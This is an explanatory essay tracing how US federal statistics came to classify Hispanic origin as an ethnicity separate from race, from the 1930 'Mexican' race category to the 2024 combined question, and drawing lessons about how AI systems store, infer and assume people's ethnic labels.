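# Hispanic Origin as an Ethnicity Separate from Race in US Statistics, and What It Teaches About Identity Labels in AI Systems

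## Background: how the United States came to ask about Hispanic origin separately from race

The United States government classifies Hispanic origin in its statistics as an ethnicity, separate from race. The census form has separate questions about whether a person is of Hispanic, Latino or Spanish origin and about the person's race. A Hispanic person may give any answer to the race question, including White, Black, Asian, American Indian or several of these at once. The Census Bureau has asked every household both questions since 1980.

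AI systems also sort people into groups such as Hispanic, Black and White, mostly without asking them. The census is a useful comparison because officials spent decades arguing, largely in public, over what such a label means, who should assign it and what it is for.

### From a race to a question about origin, 1930 to 1970

The 1930 census was the first and last to list "Mexican" as a race. Census-takers decided which race to write down for each person. Their instructions were to record as Mexican anyone who was born in Mexico, or had parents born there, and who was "not definitely white, Negro, Indian, Chinese, or Japanese." They recorded more than 1.4 million people as Mexican, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*.

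The count depended heavily on the census-taker. Jacobson (2023) points out in *Counting the State* that about a fifth of those 1.4 million had been born in the United States to US-born parents, so the instructions did not cover them. In Arizona the census-takers counted 114,173 Mexicans, close to the 117,342 that historians have since estimated from birthplace, language and other evidence. In New Mexico they counted 59,340, against an estimate of 169,769. Jacobson attributes the difference to state politics. New Mexico's leaders had long insisted that their Spanish-speaking residents were Spanish Americans and therefore White, while Arizona had segregated similar families.

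Many Mexican Americans objected to the category because a label other than White could expose them to legal discrimination. In 1936 El Paso, Texas, decided to register their births and deaths as "colored," hoping to lower its infant mortality rate for Whites, and city officials cited the federal government as their model. Residents organised against the city and then against the federal government. By October the Commerce Department, which runs the Census Bureau, had agreed to drop the category. In later publications, the bureau gave a different reason, that the 1930 figures were inaccurate, and the New Mexico numbers suggest that they were.

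Census-takers went back to recording Mexicans as White. By 1960 they recorded everyone of "Latin descent," including Puerto Ricans, as White unless they judged the person to be "definitely Negro, Indian, or some other race." The wording comes from *Recommendations From the Interagency Committee* (1997), a review by federal officials for the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The Census Bureau still wanted separate figures, so it used the language a person had spoken in early childhood as a proxy in 1940, and Spanish surnames in five southwestern states in 1950 and 1960.

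After the civil rights laws and social programmes of the 1960s, proving discrimination or claiming a share of federal money required knowing how large a group was. A federal committee on Mexican American affairs pressed for a question that people could answer for themselves, and the White House agreed, but only after the Census Bureau had printed its forms for 1970. The bureau therefore added the question to a single long form that went to 5 percent of households. (The bureau's own history gives 20 percent, the share that received either of the two long forms.) The Census Bureau made the addition in spring 1969, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *Changing the Way U.S. Hispanics Are Counted*, and put the question in an inconspicuous place on the page. It asked for the person's "origin or descent" and offered Mexican, Puerto Rican, Cuban, Central or South American, Other Spanish,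 or none of these.

The result was 9.1 million people, about 500,000 below other estimates of the time, according to the Pew Research Center. Of these, 98 to 98.5 percent appeared in the census race figures as White, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights noted in 1974, so they could not be identified from the race tables alone.

### How several peoples became one category

The 1970 census form listed nationalities but did not name the group as a whole. The sociologist G. Cristina Mora, in *Making Hispanics* (2014), traces the name and the category to dealings among government officials, activists and media executives in the 1970s and 1980s. The people they grouped together had shown little wish to be grouped. In GBH's *Who Put the Hispanic in Hispanic Heritage Month* (2017), an interview about the book, Mora says Puerto Ricans feared that the far more numerous Mexican Americans would crowd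 out their concerns. Many Cubans considered themselves White and wanted Washington to focus more on Cuba than on minority rights.

After the 1970 count, Mexican American and Puerto Rican organisations attacked the Census Bureau in the national press, and the Nixon administration pushed the bureau to appoint an advisory board. The board argued over what to call the group. Some members proposed "brown," but statisticians could not accept it because Filipinos, Native Americans and South Asians might all choose it too. "Latin American" sounded foreign, and the board wanted to present the group as an American minority with a long history in the country. "Hispanic" was nobody's favourite, but Latinos inside the Nixon and Ford administrations backed it.

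*Neither Villains nor Heroes*, Joppke's (2014) review of Mora's book, describes why each party settled. Census officials wanted a better count and less criticism. The National Council of La Raza, which had begun as a regional Mexican American group, could win more grants if it spoke for a national population. The Spanish-language television network that later became Univision could offer advertisers a bigger audience. In Mora's view, it helped that nobody defined the category closely. Language could not define it, since many grandchildren of immigrants speak no Spanish, and neither could a shared history of oppression by Anglo-Americans, which meant little to middle-class Cubans. Joppke admires the account but thinks it leaves out the politicians. Richard Nixon courted Spanish-speaking voters and raised his share of their vote from 7 percent in 1968 to 35 percent in 1972, and the first organisation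 with a name covering all these nationalities was a federal cabinet committee. This objection is about who acted first and doesn't contradict Mora's main point that the category was a settlement among people who wanted different things from it.

The settlement also explains why Hispanic became an ethnicity. Officials did not want the new category to draw people away from the other minority races. A Black Puerto Rican who had to choose between Black and Hispanic would be missing from one of the two counts. With a separate question about Hispanic origin, that person could be included in both.

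### The law, the directive and the two questions

Congress gave the category a legal basis in *Public Law 94-311* (1976). The act concerns "Americans of Spanish origin or descent," whom it describes as people who identify themselves as being of Spanish-speaking background and trace their origin to Mexico, Puerto Rico, Cuba, Central and South America or other Spanish-speaking countries. They do not have to speak Spanish themselves. The Pew Research Center's *U.S. Hispanics Are Divided on Whether Their Identity Helps or Hurts Them* explains that this definition covers about twenty countries, including Spain, but excludes Portugal and Brazil.

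Congress explained in the preamble that many of these Americans suffered discrimination and poverty, and that governments could not direct help to them without accurately assessing their needs. The act ordered four departments to publish regular statistics on this population's social, health and economic condition. It also required Spanish-language questionnaires and bilingual census-takers, after complaints in 1970 about the lack of both, and made the Office of Management and Budget responsible for a government-wide programme.

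That office already had a draft from a committee of 25 federal officials, which had begun writing common definitions in 1974 because agencies enforcing civil rights law in schools, workplaces and housing could not combine data that each had collected in its own way. The Office of Management and Budget issued the finished standard, *Race and Ethnic Standards for Federal Statistics and Administrative Reporting* (1977), on May 12 of that year. Known as Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, or SPD 15, it set four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and two ethnicities (Hispanic origin and not of Hispanic origin). The Hispanic category included anyone whose origin or culture was Mexican, Cuban, Puerto Rican, Central or South American, or otherwise Spanish, "regardless of race."

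The 1977 standard warned against treating the categories as "scientific or anthropological in nature" or using them to decide who could join a federal programme. Later versions called the categories a "social-political construct" (1997) and "sociopolitical constructs" (2024). The government tracks these groups, without claiming that they are biological, because Americans have treated one another differently based on them, and agencies need data to detect and measure that treatment.

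In 1980 the Census Bureau asked every household whether each person was of Spanish or Hispanic origin or descent, and it counted 14.6 million people who were. The bureau had sought help to make the new word familiar. According to GBH's interview with Mora, the National Council of La Raza held town halls to explain the census form, and the network that became Univision ran a day-long telethon in which performers from across Latin America held up the form to the camera. Afterwards, activists used the figures to argue for school funding with government departments, and the network used them to show advertisers "Hispanic buying power." Both uses gave people more reason to keep the category.

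After four years of review and testing, the Office of Management and Budget's next revision, *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997), made the two-question format the rule wherever people describe themselves and put the Hispanic question first. In the 1990 census, that question had come after race, and more people had skipped it. The label became "Hispanic or Latino" because usage differs between the eastern and western states. A separate category for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders brought the number of race categories to five, and people could now report more than one race. The Hispanic question still took a single answer, so someone with one Hispanic parent could not mark both yes and no. The office explained that nobody had tested the effect of allowing both answers.

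These rules governed the censuses of 2000, 2010 and 2020. The Office of Management and Budget (2024) then adopted a single combined question that lists Hispanic alongside White, Black and the other groups and lets people choose as many as apply. The government has since delayed the change. In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed asking about neither race nor ethnicity in the 2030 census.

### Categories that cross and categories that exclude

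To say that ethnicity is separate from race is to say something about logic. Race is one variable and Hispanic origin is another, and a person has a value on each. The two cross, as a small table shows for a single race:

| | Black | Not Black |
|---|---|---|
| **Hispanic** | A Dominican American who marks Black | A Mexican American who marks White |
| **Not Hispanic** | A Jamaican American who marks Black | A Korean American who marks Asian |

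All four cells have people in them. The Dominican American in the upper left is Afro-Latino, both Hispanic and Black. A list that makes each person pick one group can't record both, so it leaves that person out of either the Black total or the Hispanic total.

The 1977 version of SPD 15 permitted either separate questions on race and ethnicity or a single combined list. Separate questions, with four races and two ethnicities, gave eight combinations. The combined list had only five categories: Hispanic, non-Hispanic White, non-Hispanic Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and American Indian or Alaskan Native. It recorded no race for people who chose Hispanic, and no Hispanic origin for people who chose either of the last two categories. In the 1990 census, 8.4 percent of American Indians and Alaska Natives and 4 percent of Asians and Pacific Islanders were Hispanic. The 1997 revision allowed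 more detail by letting people report any number of five races, which gives 31 combinations, or 62 with the Hispanic question.

A single list can record both a person's Hispanic origin and their race if people may choose several entries and do so. Some of that information is lost if they are instructed to choose only one, or if they stop after their first answer.

Hispanic origin and race are logically separate, but one can still carry information about the other. In the 1970 figures, a rule that assigned "White" to every Hispanic person would have matched the records at least 98 percent of the time, but it would have been wrong about every Afro-Latino in them. Any system that guesses can likewise be highly accurate overall and still be wrong about everyone in a small group.

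### Identity labels in AI systems

An identity label in an AI system is anything the system stores, computes or assumes about which group a person belongs to. These labels take three quite different forms.

The most familiar identity label is a value in a profile, such as a field in a customer database that reads "Hispanic." The field looks the same whether the person entered the value on a form or a company guessed it from a name.

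An auditor works with probabilities instead of deciding whether each person is Hispanic. Suppose a lender has never recorded its applicants' ethnicity and wants to know whether its software rejects Hispanic applicants more often than others. The auditor can estimate from an applicant's surname and address that the applicant has a 70 percent chance of being Hispanic. If the probabilities are sound, ten such applicants count as seven Hispanic people in the totals.

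The third form is an assumption that shapes a chatbot's reply. For example, a user named Guadalupe Hernández asks for help with a college application, and the chatbot suggests an essay about growing up in an immigrant family. No database field contains the word "Hispanic," so the user has no record to look up or correct.

Any of these labels can come from asking the person or from having someone, or some program, infer it from other facts. In 1970 the Census Bureau did both in the Southwest. Counting Spanish surnames gave 4.67 million people, while the new question on Spanish origin gave 3.94 million. In Texas the two totals were within 3 percent of each other, but in New Mexico 324,248 people had Spanish surnames and only 119,049 reported a Spanish origin. Jacobson connects this difference to Texas's civil rights organisations, which had cultivated an ethnic identity, and to New Mexico's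 Hispanic politicians, who had encouraged people to think of themselves simply as Americans. She offers this explanation as plausible and does not claim to have proved it. The surname count cannot stand in for people's own answers, and the size of the error depends on where they lived.

Federal agencies do not always ask people either. Under the 2024 standard, they should let people report their own race and ethnicity wherever possible. Otherwise, they may accept an answer from someone who knows the person, match existing records, or rely on an observer's judgement. For statistical surveys, they must also record which method they used and make that record available to data users. A company could do the same for a profile field or an audit estimate, but not for a chatbot's unstated assumption, because there is no entry to annotate.

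## How people answer the two questions and what they call themselves

On the 2020 census form, the two questions come one after the other, below the spaces for name, sex and age. In a note above them, the Census Bureau asked people to answer both. The note ends with the sentence "For this census, Hispanic origins are not races."

The first question on the U.S. Census Bureau's form reads "Is Person 1 of Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish origin?" It has one box for no and four for yes: Mexican, Mexican American or Chicano; Puerto Rican; Cuban; and another origin, with a line for writing it in. The second question reads "What is Person 1's race?" It has fifteen boxes, and people may mark more than one. White, Black or African American, and American Indian or Alaska Native each have one box. Eleven boxes are for Asian and Pacific Islander groups, including Chinese, Korean and Samoan. The last box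 is "Some other race," with a line for a "race or origin."

A person of Mexican descent reads on the form that a Hispanic origin is not a race, then finds Chinese and Samoan in a list of races a few lines later. The list also gives Mayan and Aztec as examples of what to write under American Indian. These entries follow the federal categories, but someone who has never read SPD 15 can't tell from the form why Korean belongs in the second question and Mexican in the first.

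The U.S. Census Bureau's *Additional Instructions for Respondents* was less strict than the note on the form. It instructed people to base their answers on how they identify and allowed them to leave boxes unmarked. Anyone who did not identify with a listed race could write an identity on the Some Other Race line. The guidance therefore allowed people to write "Mexican" there, even though doing so went against the note.

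SPD 15 has no Some Other Race category, but the census includes one because Congress requires it, according to the National Academies' expert panel review *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023). When someone proposed deleting the category from the 2010 form, Congress barred the Census Bureau from spending money on any race question that left it out.

The panel also notes that one person often fills in the form for the whole household, so many answers counted as self-identification come from a parent, spouse or housemate.

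### Small changes in the form change the answers

Until 2000 the census asked about race before Hispanic origin. In 1987 the Census Bureau tried the reverse order on some of 515 volunteers and reported the experiment in *Context Effects for Census Measures of Race and Hispanic Origin*. The researchers thought that people who had already reported their Hispanic origin would find the race question less repetitive and would be less likely to answer "other race." Bates, Martin and colleagues analysed this experiment and repeats of it up to 1993. In most of these experiments, fewer people skipped the origin question when it came first, and the number who skipped the race question rose slightly or not at all. Fewer Hispanics also chose "other race."

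The wording of the question also affects how specifically people answer. For the 2000 census, the bureau removed the word "origin" and the examples of nationalities from the question, and more people then gave a general answer such as "Hispanic" or "Spanish" instead of a country. In 2003, the bureau tested a version with "origin" restored. *Results of the 2003 National Census Test of Race and Hispanic Questions* (Martin, Sheppard and colleagues, 2007) reports that this version cut general answers from 18.1 percent of Hispanics to 9.6 percent.

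Other groups' answers also vary with how the form is written. On the 1980 form, "English" was the first example under a question about ancestry. The bureau dropped the example in 1990, and about 17 million fewer people reported English ancestry. It is unlikely that so many people had changed their minds about their ancestors, and Martin and colleagues mention the change as a warning.

### What Hispanics answered in 2020

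The published 2020 tables divide 62.1 million Hispanics by race as follows. The percentages come from the National Academies, and the three largest counts come from Axios' *The multiracial identity revolution among U.S. Latinos* (2021). The smaller counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Race of Hispanics in the published tables | 2010 | 2020 | People in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some Other Race alone | 36.7% | 42.2% | 26.2 million |
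| Two or more races | 6.0% | 32.7% | 20.3 million |
| White alone | 53.0% | 20.3% | 12.6 million |
| American Indian or Alaska Native alone | 1.4% | 2.4% | about 1.5 million |
| Black alone | 2.5% | 1.9% | about 1.2 million |
| Asian or Pacific Islander alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | about 0.3 million |

These figures include races that the bureau filled in for people who left the question blank. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Racial Identification for the Self-Reported Hispanic or Latino Population* (2023) leaves those answers out. Without them, 8.1 percent of Hispanics gave no race and roughly another 35 percent gave an answer that the bureau classed as Some Other Race alone, for a total of 43.6 percent. The Office of Management and Budget puts the total at 43.5 percent, or more than 23 million people. In the bureau's own figures, 43.5 percent is the result for 2010. The 23 million figure is lower than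 43.5 percent of 62.1 million because it is a share of the roughly 54 million people whose answers came from a household.

Much of the fall in "White alone" in the table probably comes from changes to the census form and coding rather than from Hispanics ceasing to think of themselves as White. In 2020 the bureau added a line for writing an origin under the White box and changed how it coded what people wrote. It has never coded the same set of answers by both the old and the new rules, so the National Academies panel concluded that nobody can know how much of the shift was real.

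The bureau's working paper *Race Reporting Among the Hispanic Population* shows that 38.8 percent of Hispanics wrote an origin only in the space under White, and that 96 percent of these people marked only the White box. They make up about 37 percent of all Hispanics. The bureau counted a person who marked White and wrote "Mexican" beneath it as two races, White and Some Other Race. Of the 20 million Hispanics with two or more races, nine in ten had Some Other Race as one of them, according to KERA News (2023). The "two or more races" row therefore includes many people who marked only White, and who are missing from the "White alone" row.

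The 43.6 percent figure is more reliable, since it barely changed even though the form and the coding did. It also poses a problem for anyone building a system to predict race, because testing such a system means comparing its predictions with people's own answers. More than four in ten Hispanics have given no answer that matches any of the listed races, so a prediction of "White" or "Black" for one of them can't be scored as right or wrong. A test that drops these people measures the system's accuracy only for the rest.

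### Misunderstanding, or a different idea of race

These answers have two main explanations. One is that people misunderstand the form and think the race question repeats the one they just answered, so they skip it or give the same answer again. The other is that they understand the form and consider Hispanic their race.

Jens Manuel Krogstad of the Pew Research Center told KERA News that many people do not see the distinction between race and ethnicity. *Improving public health data collection approaches across populations*, an evaluation of a programme that encouraged people to eat fruit and vegetables, quotes an interviewer whose respondents would reply, "Well, I'm Latino. What else do you want me to tell you?" Martin and colleagues cite interviews from the 1990s in which a number of Hispanics thought the two questions were redundant.

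But the remark about being Latino fits the second explanation just as well. The respondent may have misunderstood the question, or may have understood it and answered accurately. Remarks like this can't show which is true, but an experiment can help. If people misunderstand the question, a clearer form should lead most of them to name a listed race.

In 2003, the Census Bureau tested changes to the two questions by mailing eight versions of the form to about 160,000 households, and about two-thirds replied. Some versions had a fuller instruction explaining that the survey treated Hispanic origin as different from race and asking for different answers to the two questions. A further note by the race question said that Hispanics may be of any race. Some versions also omitted the "Some Other Race" box.

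The instruction alone raised the share of Hispanics who gave a listed race from 56.1 to 62.2 percent. Removing the Some Other Race box raised it slightly more, from 54.1 to 62.4 percent, but also increased the share who skipped the question from 20.5 to 26.9 percent. With both changes, 68.7 percent gave a listed race, 22.5 percent left the question blank, and 8.8 percent gave an answer that the bureau still had to class as Some Other Race, for instance by writing "Hispanic" in a space meant for something else.

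Together, the two changes cut the share of Hispanics without a listed race by about a third, from 45.9 to 31.3 percent. That third probably includes people who had misunderstood, as well as some who understood but marked White because the box they wanted was gone. It is hard to attribute the remaining two-thirds to unclear instructions, although the test covered only households that returned their forms by mail. The instruction also led more people to skip the question on Hispanic origin (4.7 percent, up from 3.3).

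Other evidence favours the second explanation. *Spotlight on U.S. Census Bureau Research to Inform Discussions* (Jones and Ramirez, 2023) reports that about 70 percent of Hispanic respondents marked only Hispanic in bureau tests of a combined question, and follow-up interviews confirmed that they preferred to identify this way. For *Part-Latinos and Racial Reporting in the Census* (2016), Miyawaki interviewed 50 New Yorkers with one Latino parent and one White, Black or Asian parent. Their answers depended largely on the design of the question, and often on the lack of a Hispanic option under race. The published share of Hispanics under Some Other Race alone was 42.7 percent in 1990, 42.2 in 2000, 36.7 in 2010 and 42.2 in 2020. Mistakes could produce similar shares for thirty years, but it seems more likely that respondents were expressing an opinion.

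The Office of Management and Budget drew on both explanations when it changed the standard in 2024. It quoted a working group's report of "confusion" over the separate questions, and it treated the missing and Some Other Race answers as a sign that the categories no longer matched how people prefer to identify. It also described non-response as increasing, but the share of Hispanics who skipped the race question fell from 13.0 percent in 2010 to 8.1 percent in 2020. A better argument for the change is that the 43.6 percent figure has stayed nearly the same.

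Some scholars accept that many people call Hispanic their race but still think the government should keep Hispanic origin separate from race. The UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Institute's *Latino is not a race* argues that race, ethnicity and nationality are distinct and that federal forms should define all three. The institute also wants a question on "street race," the race strangers would assume on seeing a person. In a pair of opinion pieces by Vargas and Hernández, the legal scholar Tanya Katerí Hernández rejects the idea that Latinos are too mixed to have a race. The Economic Policy Institute's *Multidimensional identities of the Hispanic population in the United States* takes a middle position, proposing to keep self-identification but add more objective questions about background.

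These writers care about what the data are for. A dark-skinned Dominican and a light-skinned Argentine may both say that their race is Latino, and a landlord may treat them quite differently. Detecting that difference takes more than an honest answer about identity, even from someone who understood the question well. One side wants to know who people think they are and the other wants to know how they are likely to be treated, so rewording the question will not settle the disagreement. An AI developer who asks for "race" without deciding which of these they want to know will have the same problem.

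### What the two-question form does to the people who fill it in

In *Enumeration or Exclusion?*, Straka, Martinez and Gaither (2025) studied how the form makes people feel, whereas most research on it has focused on whether it produces good data. They ran four experiments with more than 1,300 Latino participants in total, some before and after the 2020 presidential election and others leading up to the 2024 election.

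Participants filled in a mock census form that put the Latino category either in a separate question, as in the real census, or in a single list with White, Black, Asian and the other categories. The researchers also varied whether the form had a question about citizenship. They then measured whether participants felt that their identity was under threat, whether they felt excluded by institutions, how they thought others saw Latinos, and how strongly they identified as Latino and as American.

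According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Study*, people who had filled in the two-question version felt more threatened and excluded than those who had filled in the combined version. They thought that others viewed Latinos more negatively, and they identified less strongly both as Latino and as American. They also saw Latinos as a less cohesive group and as less typical of American society. Straka told the bureau that separating the questions had these effects whether the form used the word "race" or "ethnicity."

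This last result bears on the argument about misunderstanding. If technical vocabulary were the only thing confusing people, changing it ought to help. And a form that leaves a person's group off the main list might well make them feel less American, but it isn't obvious why a confusing form would.

The experiments have limits. Participants in a psychology study give a mock form more attention than most people give a real census form, and a feeling measured in the same session may not last until the next day. Even if the direction of the effect is right, a small average change in a questionnaire score would be a weak reason to redesign a census. The exact figures need to be read with the journal's correction, *Corrigendum to "Enumeration or Exclusion?"*, published on February 21, 2026.

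In 2020, when the Trump administration's attempt to add a citizenship question to the census was still in the news, the question made participants feel strongly that they did not belong. By 2024 that effect had largely faded, though people still worried that others would take them for undocumented immigrants. The question and its placement had not changed, which is a reason not to treat the results of any single experiment on identity questions as permanent.

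Hispanics also disagree among themselves, which the average doesn't show. In a Duke University doctoral dissertation, *U.S. Latine Racial Ethnic Identification and Demographic Form Presentation Preferences Across Development*, Muñoz (2026) surveyed Mexican American and Cuban American adults about which form they would rather fill in. The Mexican Americans preferred one that listed Latino as a race, and the Cuban Americans preferred one that listed it as an ethnicity. Across both groups, people who scored higher on American acculturation (how far they had taken up American culture) were more likely to prefer the ethnicity form.

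Muñoz proposes two explanations for these preferences. People who think of being Latino mainly as a heritage passed on through family and customs would see it as an ethnicity, while people who have experienced discrimination or have darker skin would see it as a race, because others have treated it as one. Her interviews with children aged 9 to 14 partly support this. Children with darker skin and parents who had experienced discrimination were more likely to choose the race form. The younger children preferred the ethnicity form, and the older ones preferred the race form.

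In Muñoz's focus groups, college students said that their Latino identity was an ethnicity and explained it by their ties to the culture. Yet most of them said they would prefer a form that listed Latino as a race. Muñoz reports some confusion about the two terms. She also suggests that how people see themselves can differ from where they want to appear on a form, perhaps because a form places them among all the other groups in the country. Her supervisor, Sarah Gaither, co-authored the mock-form experiments, so the two bodies of work are not fully independent.

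Asking "what Hispanics want" is therefore a poor way to choose a format. A company surveying its customers in Miami could reach the opposite conclusion from one surveying its customers in San Antonio, and both could be right about their own customers.

### Answers that change over time

So far the same person might answer differently because the form is different. People also answer differently from one decade to the next.

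In *America's Churning Races* (2017), Carolyn Liebler and colleagues compared each person's answers in the 2000 and 2010 censuses for 162 million people. About 6 percent had a different answer on race, Hispanic origin or both. Of those recorded as Hispanic in 2000, 13 percent were recorded as non-Hispanic in 2010. Only 1 percent of non-Hispanics moved the other way, but there are so many more non-Hispanics that the two flows partly cancel out, which makes the totals look far steadier than individual answers.

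Some answers changed for reasons other than a change of mind. A mother may have answered for her son in 2000, for example, and he may have answered for himself in 2010. The 2010 census also restored the word "origin" and the examples to the Hispanic question. The cause makes little difference to a record keeper, because the old entry no longer matches the latest answer either way. Nobody has published the same comparison for 2010 and 2020. The National Academies panel noted that the Census Bureau had not looked at whether people counted in both censuses reported a different race in 2020.

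Over generations, the change mostly runs in one direction, as descendants of Hispanic immigrants stop reporting a Hispanic origin. The economists Brian Duncan and Stephen Trejo call this ethnic attrition. Their 2011 paper, *Intermarriage and the Intergenerational Transmission of Ethnic Identity and Human Capital for Mexican Americans*, used a survey that records where people and their parents were born. For children living with their parents, the survey therefore also shows where the grandparents were born. Among these third-generation children with a grandparent born in Mexico, about 30 percent were not identified as Mexican in their household's answer to the question on Hispanic origin.

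Intermarriage accounts for much of this. A child with one Mexican American grandparent and three Irish American ones can truthfully answer the origin question in several ways. Families who stop reporting a Mexican origin tend to have more education than those who continue, which distorts the statistics. Their success counts towards the non-Hispanic average, so Mexican Americans appear to make less progress between generations than they do. The Economic Policy Institute also warns that it is hard to track how Hispanics in general are doing, because people whose families have been in the country longer are more likely to stop identifying as Hispanic.

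Other questions on a form can also change who is reported as Hispanic. In *Sensitive Questions, Spillover Effects, and Asking about Citizenship on the US Census*, Baum, Dietrich and colleagues ran an experiment with 9,035 people and found that those who got a form with a citizenship question reported fewer Hispanic household members. A later article, *Citizenship question effects on household survey response*, reports such an effect for people of Mexican or Central American origin, but no significant one for Cubans or for Puerto Ricans, who are citizens by birth. Fear of what the government might do with the answers seems to have led some households either to leave Hispanic members off the form or to list them as non-Hispanic.

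A label in a database stays the same even if the person would now answer differently. Suppose a company asked its customers about their origin ten years ago and recorded 1,000 of them as Hispanic. If they change their answers as often as people did between 2000 and 2010, about 130 would now answer differently, and nothing in the database would show which ones. A newer AI model trained on the old answers would not help, because it would learn to reproduce them. The company could ask again. Otherwise, it could keep the date of each answer, the wording of the question and a note of who replied, so that anyone using the label later could judge how much to trust it.

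Labels inferred from surnames can also go wrong because a surname usually passes to a grandchild whether or not the grandchild still identifies as Hispanic. A system that relies on surnames will label some of the people Duncan and Trejo describe as Hispanic, with the same confidence as for their grandparents. Whether this is an error again depends on what the label is for. The grandchild would not choose the label, but an employer who reads the surname on a job application might still treat the grandchild as Hispanic.

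### Hispanic, Latino, Latinx, or Mexican

Even people who say yes to the Hispanic question often prefer another word for themselves. In October 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 4,923 Hispanic adults in English and Spanish and asked which label they used most often. Fifty-three percent chose a label based on their country of origin, with 35 percent using it alone, such as Mexican or Cuban, and 18 percent joining it to "American." Another 27 percent chose a word for the whole group, such as Hispanic or Latino, with or without "American." The label used most often by 18 percent was just American.

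Few Hispanic people use only one label. At some point in their lives, 84 percent had called themselves by a word for the whole group, 80 percent by their country of origin and 59 percent simply American. The same woman may call herself Salvadoran with her cousins, Latina at college and Hispanic on a mortgage application, and none of these is a mistake. A database field that holds only one value will record only the label she gave that day.

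The labels people use shift with each generation, much as the work on attrition would predict. Among immigrants, in which Pew includes people born in Puerto Rico, 67 percent most often used a label that named their country or place of origin. The share was 49 percent in the second generation (people born in the United States to at least one immigrant parent) and 34 percent in the third and later generations (those whose parents were both born in the United States). In that last group, 40 percent most often called themselves only American. Pew also asked whether people thought of themselves as "a typical American." Overall, 48 percent of Hispanics said they did, but the share was 27 percent among immigrants and 72 percent in the third and later generations.

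The figures for later generations probably understate the drift. This part of Pew's survey covered only people who identify as Hispanic, so it left out immigrants' grandchildren who no longer do.

The labels people choose also vary by national origin. Puerto Ricans are the most likely to use the name of their own group, and 70 percent most often call themselves Puerto Rican, with or without "American."

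Pew asked separately which word people would choose for the group as a whole. Hispanic was preferred by 54 percent and Latino by 30 percent, while 14 percent had no preference. Hispanic led in almost every group Pew looked at, although immigrants and adults under 30 were slightly less likely to prefer it. People of South American origin were the exception, with 53 percent preferring Latino and 31 percent preferring Hispanic.

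Only 1 percent chose Latinx and 1 percent chose Latine, two newer words meant to avoid grammatical gender. In Spanish a man is Latino and a woman Latina, and the masculine plural, Latinos, covers a mixed group. Supporters of the new forms object that this treats men as the default and leaves out people who are neither men nor women. Critics reply that the "x" ending is awkward to pronounce in Spanish and that Latinx came from universities and activists, not from most of the people it describes. Latine is partly a response to the pronunciation complaint, since Spanish speakers can say its ending easily.

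Most Hispanic adults who have heard of the word Latinx dislike it. In an earlier Pew survey, from late 2023, 47 percent of Hispanic adults had heard of the word, more than in the past, and 4 percent had used it for themselves. Three-quarters of those who had heard of it said that people should not use it for the Hispanic population. This is a stronger finding than the 1 percent, which could have meant only that most people preferred another term.

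Straka and colleagues and Muñoz use "Latine" because they want a term that leaves nobody out, though hardly anyone in the groups they study prefers it. In health research, a study in *JAMA Network Open* found no consensus on a preferred label. Boston University's *Hispanic, Latino/a, Latinx, and Latine* presents a commentary by Carlos Rodriguez-Diaz on what that lack of agreement means for research and policy. Only 1 percent of Hispanic adults prefer Latinx for the group, but that is no reason to correct a nonbinary student who uses it.

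The survey is useful mainly for choosing what to call a large group of people who have expressed no preference. Hispanic is the safest choice in most of the United States, and Latino is better for an audience that is mainly South American. The group's preferred term is a poor guide to what to call one person, whether the writer is a census official or a chatbot, because more than half of Hispanic adults would normally name a country first, and a writer who doesn't know which country would have to guess.

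## Merging the two questions into one

In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget adopted a combined question that reads "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" Respondents are instructed to select all that apply from seven broad boxes: Hispanic or Latino, White, Black or African American, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and Middle Eastern or North African, which is new. Most of the broad boxes have smaller ones beneath them. Those under Hispanic or Latino are Mexican, Puerto Rican, Salvadoran, Cuban, Dominican and Guatemalan, with a space for any other origin.

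On the new form, a Mexican American can give a complete answer by marking only Hispanic and Mexican. A Black Dominican can mark both Hispanic and Black, as she could on the old form, but the old form had a separate race question for her to answer even after she had said she was Hispanic. Now she has to notice that a second box applies to her and decide to mark it. Much of the dispute over the combined question is about how many people will mark that second box.

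### The 2010 and 2015 tests

The Census Bureau tested combined questions alongside the 2010 census in the Alternative Questionnaire Experiment. In a video presenting the bureau's research, bureau officials Bentley and Jones (2017) said that up to 7 percent of people fell under Some Other Race when the questions were separate, and under half a percent when they were combined. On the combined form, the White share dropped to roughly the non-Hispanic White share on a two-question form. The Hispanic, Black, Asian and American Indian shares did not fall, and fewer people left the question blank. The bureau also ran 67 focus groups with about 800 people, many of whom liked the combined form because it gave every group its own box and writing line.

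The 2010 version of the combined question had no boxes for Mexican, Puerto Rican and Cuban, so fewer Hispanics gave a specific origin. For the much larger 2015 National Content Test, the bureau therefore added a version with detailed boxes. It sent forms to 1.2 million housing units, including some in Puerto Rico, and randomly assigned them to separate questions, a combined question with write-in lines, or a combined question with detailed boxes. *Overview of 2015 National Content Test Analysis Report on Race & Ethnicity* (Jones and Bentley, 2017) reports a response rate of 51.9 percent. The bureau then reinterviewed people in about 75,000 cases to learn how they understood the questions and preferred to identify.

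*New OMB's Race and Ethnicity Standards Will Affect How Americans Self-Identify* (Flores, Telles and Ventura, 2024) reprints the main percentages from the bureau's full report for people who answered online. Moving from separate questions to the combined question with detailed boxes cut Some Other Race from 10.2 to 1.0 percent of respondents and White from 78.6 to 75.0 percent. Hispanic rose from 11.3 to 12.3 percent, and Black stayed at 8.3 percent. The bureau's officials reported no change in the other major groups, although in the same figures American Indian or Alaska Native fell from 4.2 to 3.6 percent.

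The combined question most clearly reduced missing answers. On paper, 27 percent of Hispanics skipped the separate race question. Online, where the program prompted people once if they tried to move on without answering, about 2 percent of Hispanics skipped it, which was still more than the share of all respondents who skipped the combined question. Hispanics who got the combined question with detailed boxes were also more likely to give the same answer when the bureau interviewed them again. For most other groups, the format made little difference to consistency.

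The steep drop in Some Other Race answers overstates the new form's improvement, because an answer of "Mexican" counts as Some Other Race on the old form's race question and as Hispanic on the new form. Bentley and Jones acknowledged that part of the difference came from how the bureau edits Hispanic answers, though they attributed most of it to Hispanics finding a category for themselves.

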